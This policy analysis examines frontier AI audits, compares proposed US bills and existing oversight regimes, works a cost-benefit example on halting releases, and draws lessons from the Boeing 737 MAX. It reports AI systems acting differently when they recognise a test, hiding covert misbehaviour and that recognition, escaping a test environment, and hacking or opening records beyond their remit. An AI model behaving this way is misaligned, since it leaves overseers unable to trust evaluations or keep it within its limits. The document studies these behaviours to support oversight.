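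The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Today that liability is uncertain. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is not excused because its models acted on their own. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Clear liability would give a company a financial reason to act on an auditor's warning, even without an official order.

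Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals based on approval before release. The other two give officials emergency powers to stop a model, but only after they find a danger. An unfinished review would therefore delay a model only under the MONITOR Act, unless Congress added an exception like OpenAI's.

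| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December |
| Regulator | In the Commerce Department | In the Commerce Department | In the Commerce Department |
| What stops a model | An order over an imminent catastrophic risk | An order over a serious and immediate danger | Lack of approval |
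| Starting position | Release is allowed | Release is allowed | Release has to wait |
| How it reaches models before release | Licensed assessors review internal use (July text) | Government evaluators work inside the company | Officials must approve the release |

Transformer reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Earlier in the year, however, federal rules were commonly proposed in exchange for overriding state laws. A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had praised the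 July version for its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

### The arguments over approval

The vice president made clear on the day of the accord that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

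Trump gave a practical reason, telling reporters that models are "very complex" and that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" so far. METR's reviews show that a competent outsider does need a lot of time and access, but so will the auditors that the companies have just promised to hire. Outsiders who can understand a model well enough to audit it for a board can do the same for a government, provided the government can recruit them.

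Huang argued that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", because companies are developing safety technology alongside more capable models. If he is right, a well-run approval process should be only a small burden on the most careful companies. But the two can conflict when a launch is close and the safety work isn't finished, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's blueprint makes a more careful case against approval. It warns against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" when several evaluators with different expertise could examine a model. It also defends iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in small steps and learning from each, which a slow review of every update would discourage. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor from controlling a company's releases, but thinks that losing the only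 way to block a release reduces safety. Frequent updates are a problem for any approval system, and OpenAI itself suggests defining in advance how much a model must change before it needs a new evaluation.

Some opposition in Congress is about timing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Such rapid change is a reason to let a regulator update technical rules without a new act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act's July text would do that by requiring a yearly review of the rules on safety frameworks.

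The sponsors reply mainly by citing the companies' record. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said, adding that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". In July, days after a model had broken out of its developer's test environment, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. These incidents are strong evidence for compulsory reporting and for oversight of internal testing, but weaker evidence for approval before release, because the models involved had not reached the stage at which a company would have sought approval.

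Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argues that only a law can extend it to every company. The accord supports his argument, since it is not binding on its six signatories and does not mention a developer that stayed away. Maloy makes a more modest case for acting before release, saying that companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

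## Whether auditors should have the power to halt

The bills in Congress differ on who should be able to stop a model, and so do the arrangements already in use. The table compares the nine cases on the five questions.

| Case | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees and publishes | When | If safeguards fall short | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR took no fee for its autumn visit | Confidential risk reports, later staff and data; Anthropic can redact | After release | Anthropic decides | Models stay in use |
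| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models and records; OpenAI can request redactions | During training and internal use | OpenAI decides | Release can go ahead |
| US and British testing | Governments | Models, often with safeguards reduced; US results stay private | Usually before release | Developer decides, though US officials have used other powers | Release can go ahead |
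| Illinois audit | Developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials; developer publishes a redacted report | Yearly from 2028 | Possible fine | Models stay in use |
| EU platform audits | Platform | Staff, premises and systems; regulators get the full report | Yearly | Platform complies or explains; possible fine | Service keeps running |
| OpenAI's own review | OpenAI's management | Internal test results; little is public | Before release | Chief executive decides; the foundation's board can overrule | Executives can decide without it |
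| EU AI Act, frontier models | Developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | "Appropriate" access; the Commission's experts can get an employee's access | Before and after release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Release can go ahead |
| China's filing | Company tests itself or hires a tester, then the state reviews | Sample answers and training data; only approvals are public | Before public launch | No launch | No launch |
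| White House accord | Company | Not specified | During training and deployment | Board committee must see that managers fix the fault | Not specified |

China is the only place where an unfinished review keeps a frontier model from the public, and the Chinese test is mainly about speech. Europe's certificates for face recognition and similar systems are due to work the same way from December 2027, and a private testing company will often have the power to refuse them. None of the nine cases gives a private auditor that power over a frontier model. Most of the recent proposals would give it to a government body, which would use the auditor's report as evidence.

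### Will companies act on expensive findings?

The main argument for a power to halt is that companies will otherwise ignore findings that cost them money. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. Khan calls audits and disclosure a "detection layer", which binds nobody without a "consequence layer". In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, calls companies' voluntary disclosures good but does not think goodwill is enough.

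Companies do act on findings that are easy to fix. Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within a day of METR reporting it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the auditor Anna August describes a similar case at a university, where a chatbot meant for general questions had started opening students' personal records. The university's engineers fixed the problem as soon as they learned of it, though no rule required them even to record the incident.

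Developers have a mixed record of acting on findings that are expensive to address. X refused its auditor's recommendations on risk assessment, and Anthropic kept exposing its models' written reasoning to grading pressure after METR had advised against it. But OpenAI, acting on its own conclusions, gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training, both at considerable cost, when no auditor could have forced it to. No outside audit is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model's release in the United States or Europe.

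A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to throttle them. Companies do have the right and the ability, but they have less reason to throttle a model when a competitor is about to release a similar one. A binding rule would help most in that situation.

OpenAI wants federal testing to shift safety work "toward preventing harm before it occurs", but under its blueprint a test can prevent harm only if the developer chooses to act on the results.

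### Would a veto improve access?

If a release had to wait for a finished audit, a developer that withheld records would delay its own launch. At present it loses little by withholding them. OpenAI, for example, can release models while it argues with Apollo about access.

This is a good argument, but a developer with an incentive to finish and pass the audit would not necessarily volunteer bad news. In its answers about the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic told METR about flaws in one of its own experiments. METR could not delay the model, so Anthropic risked little by being frank. A company facing a veto might say less. Karnofsky described similar pressure inside Anthropic under its old commitment to pause. A power to halt would therefore need to come with a duty to disclose known problems and with penalties for hiding them.

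### Delay and the shortage of auditors

METR's autumn visit to Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If a review of that length began when a model was finished, the developer would have to wait most of the time it usually takes to produce the next model. Reviewers could shorten the wait by starting during training, as OpenAI's assessors are supposed to. Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a new model from people who would use it to fix software.

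Auditors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous, secure assessments, and that assessors designed their tests inconsistently because technical standards were lacking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

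A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would ease the shortage by creating a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. That seems plausible, since guaranteed demand usually draws people into a profession. But training new auditors would take years, and a veto that took effect sooner would depend on the few who exist now.

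Requiring approval could also favour the largest companies. Khan warns that audits and tests before release would act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to join the frontier developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal would exempt any developer with at most $500 million a year in AI revenue and at most $1 billion in research spending. This would protect small companies, but one that exceeded either limit would face the full burden at once.

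### Political misuse and yes-or-no verdicts

A government could use a power to halt against a company it dislikes, or influence who counts as an auditor. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

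Conflict-of-interest rules, which apply to every auditor, can fairly cover such ties. Without such rules, officials could use the same accusation to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Some suggested replacements would be worse. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but competitors who could veto each other's launches would have an obvious motive to do so.

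A veto would also force auditors to answer yes or no when the evidence is complicated. In October METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating but not the argument behind it. With a veto, METR would have had to either approve a poor argument or stop models it did not think were dangerous.

Auditors of European platforms already have to reach formal conclusions, and several declined to do so on the matters the Commission was investigating. An auditor with the power to halt deployment could cost a client billions, so it would have even more reason to avoid reaching a conclusion. It might also approve too readily for fear of losing the client, or object to everything for fear of being blamed for a disaster.

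### A worked example with invented numbers

How good does an audit have to be before its findings should automatically stop a release? All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 5 per cent of new models have a serious fault, and an audit detects the fault in 60 per cent of the faulty models but raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit correctly flags 30 of the 50 faulty ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 30 of its 125 findings, or 24 per cent, are correct.

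Let C be the cost of a halt, including the benefits that users go without. Let H be the harm that halting a faulty model averts on average. Each correct halt gains H − C, and each mistaken one loses C. Halting on every finding pays if

0.03(H − C) > 0.095C,

which means that H must be more than about 4.2 times C.

But the company might have acted on some of the findings anyway. If it would have acted on half of the true findings and half of the false ones, compulsion adds only the other half of each, which halves the gain, or the loss if H is below 4.2C. The break-even point stays the same at this or any other rate below 100 per cent, as long as the company treats true and false findings alike.

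The result changes if the company can tell true findings from false ones, for example if it acts on 90 per cent of the true findings and only 20 per cent of the false ones.

| Per 1,000 models | Faulty models halted | Sound models halted | Pays if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on every finding | 30 | 95 | about 4.2C |
| The company decides | 27 | 19 | about 1.7C |
| What compulsion adds | 3 | 76 | about 26C |

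Compared with leaving the decision to the company, halting on every finding now stops three more faulty models but also 76 more sound ones, so it is justified only if H exceeds about 26C. If H is 10C, leaving the decision to the company gives a net gain of 224C per 1,000 models, compared with 175C for halting on every finding.

For catastrophic risks, H could easily exceed 26C, but H is the average harm, not the worst case. If a halt costs $500 million, the break-even point is about $13 billion. A fault with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an average harm of $100 billion, so compulsion is clearly worthwhile. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the average is $10 billion and compulsion is not quite worthwhile.

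The answer depends mainly on whether companies really are this good at recognising true findings. They know their models better than any auditor does, but they also have a motive to dismiss findings that are expensive to act on. If a company acted on only 20 per cent of true findings and 50 per cent of false ones, perhaps because the real faults were harder to fix, compulsion would do more good than harm once H exceeded about 3C. There are no public data on how often companies act on either kind of finding.

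### Models that behave differently under test

The example assumes that an audit catches 60 per cent of faulty models. The true rate could be much lower for faults in a model's behaviour, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test or the person running it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues give the figures behind Transluce's August 2026 finding that models respond differently to different users. They tested Claude models with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, unknown employees of the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. With the well-known AI researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

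The shifts were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The team then tested 24 models from six families, and reported confidence was lower with her than with ordinary users in 22 of them.

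Zhong and colleagues did not find these effects obviously harmful in the situations they tested, but newer models seldom reveal them. In these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 per cent of its written reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can have larger effects. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed the parts of its reasoning that mentioned being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

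If this kind of behaviour cut the detection rate in the example from 60 to 20 per cent, with the same number of false alarms, halting on every finding would be worthwhile only if H exceeded 10.5C. A regulator would also learn very little from a clean result, because a model that passed would have a 4.5 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 5 per cent before the audit. With the original detection rate, the chance would have fallen to 2.3 per cent.

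So weak tests are a reason not to halt a model automatically on a finding, and also a reason not to approve one just because the audit found nothing. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same tools as a company's own testers, including access to the model's internal activity and ways to suppress its awareness of being tested. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of real use would not let auditors anticipate new problems. The two methods would work better together, since auditors can use deliberate tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred and samples to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

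### Auditors report and a regulator decides

A middle course would let auditors describe what they found, with all its uncertainty, and leave the decision to a public body. Anthropic (2026) set out such a system in its Advanced AI Framework in June. An independent evaluator would examine the developer's risk report, question its staff, test its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act if it established one of four violations:

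1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could seek a fine, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests several optional limits on this power. The agency might have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. It might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

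Anthropic's plan treats an unfinished audit much more strictly than OpenAI's blueprint does. Under the third violation the plan lists, a developer that kept an evaluator from seeing enough could lose the right to deploy its next model. Apollo's complaint about OpenAI would then be a matter for a regulator. Anthropic might have broken the rule too, given how little METR saw for its October review.

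The limits would also have made the June order against Fable 5 harder to issue. The agency would have needed an evaluator's finding of significant risk, or another listed violation, and would have had to explain why comparable models could stay on sale. But the limits might also prevent the agency from acting on dangers that only the government knows about, such as a planned attack described in a classified report.

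The METR review reveals a less obvious gap in the four rules. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate but did not find a significant risk. If the evaluator had had full access, that combination would have broken none of the rules. A developer could keep deploying models whose safety it had failed to demonstrate, as long as nobody had concluded that they were dangerous. A fifth rule, broken when the evaluator finds a risk report inadequate, would close the gap, but it would make the regulator depend more on the evaluator's judgment.

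To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It would also consider having evaluators paid from a common industry fund. These measures would do more to make evaluators independent than the rules in Illinois.

In the worked example, a regulator that upheld 90 per cent of true findings and 20 per cent of false ones would do as well as the discerning company, without depending on the company's willingness to act. But a regulator needs skilled staff to judge findings that accurately, and the American and European testing units are still small. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing, which they see as a complement to regulation, and they stress that auditors need meaningful standards to apply.

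The middle course can also come too late if it begins at release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a thief can steal a model's files as soon as the company has trained it. Cancelling the release prevents neither such theft nor misuse by the company's own staff. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast them before training. Anthropic's reporting rules cover risks from internal use, but the framework does not specify whether the agency could stop a developer from using a model internally.

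### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a power to halt deployment that frontier AI regulation mostly lacks. A new aircraft cannot carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, and the agency can ground it later. The Boeing 737 MAX is a test of whether this power is enough.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes the sequence of events.

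1. On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first model of the 737 MAX, and an airline began flying passengers on it in May.
2. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.
3. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.
4. The aircraft was then grounded for 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

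The crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery work in Indonesia. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. But under a programme required by Congress, manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not give these employees enough independence. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

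Boeing had some of the missing information. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had in several cases failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised a concern within the company in 2016 but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also withheld a test result on how slowly a pilot might respond to an MCAS failure, though it had no legal duty to share it.

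Boeing needed the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX but still did not tell the FAA everything it knew, which counts against the hope that a veto alone will give auditors good access. The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash, but the 737 MAX was still flying when the second crash happened.

The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. According to Good Morning America, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died". An Illinois auditor could similarly find that a developer had followed every rule in a weak framework.

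The case does not show that approval is useless. The inspector general also noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and the grounding kept the aircraft from carrying passengers while Boeing and the regulators dealt with its faults. To prevent the deaths, regulators would have needed independent checking and full disclosure as well as the power to halt.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened oversight of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The inspector general then made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. DeFazio urged the FAA to carry out the new law without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

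The inspector general's website still lists two of the recommendations as open. One is that the FAA update its rule on certifying new technology in existing aircraft designs. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding something as new as MCAS. Europe's code of practice for AI has a similar weakness because it exempts models comparable to earlier ones from outside evaluation.
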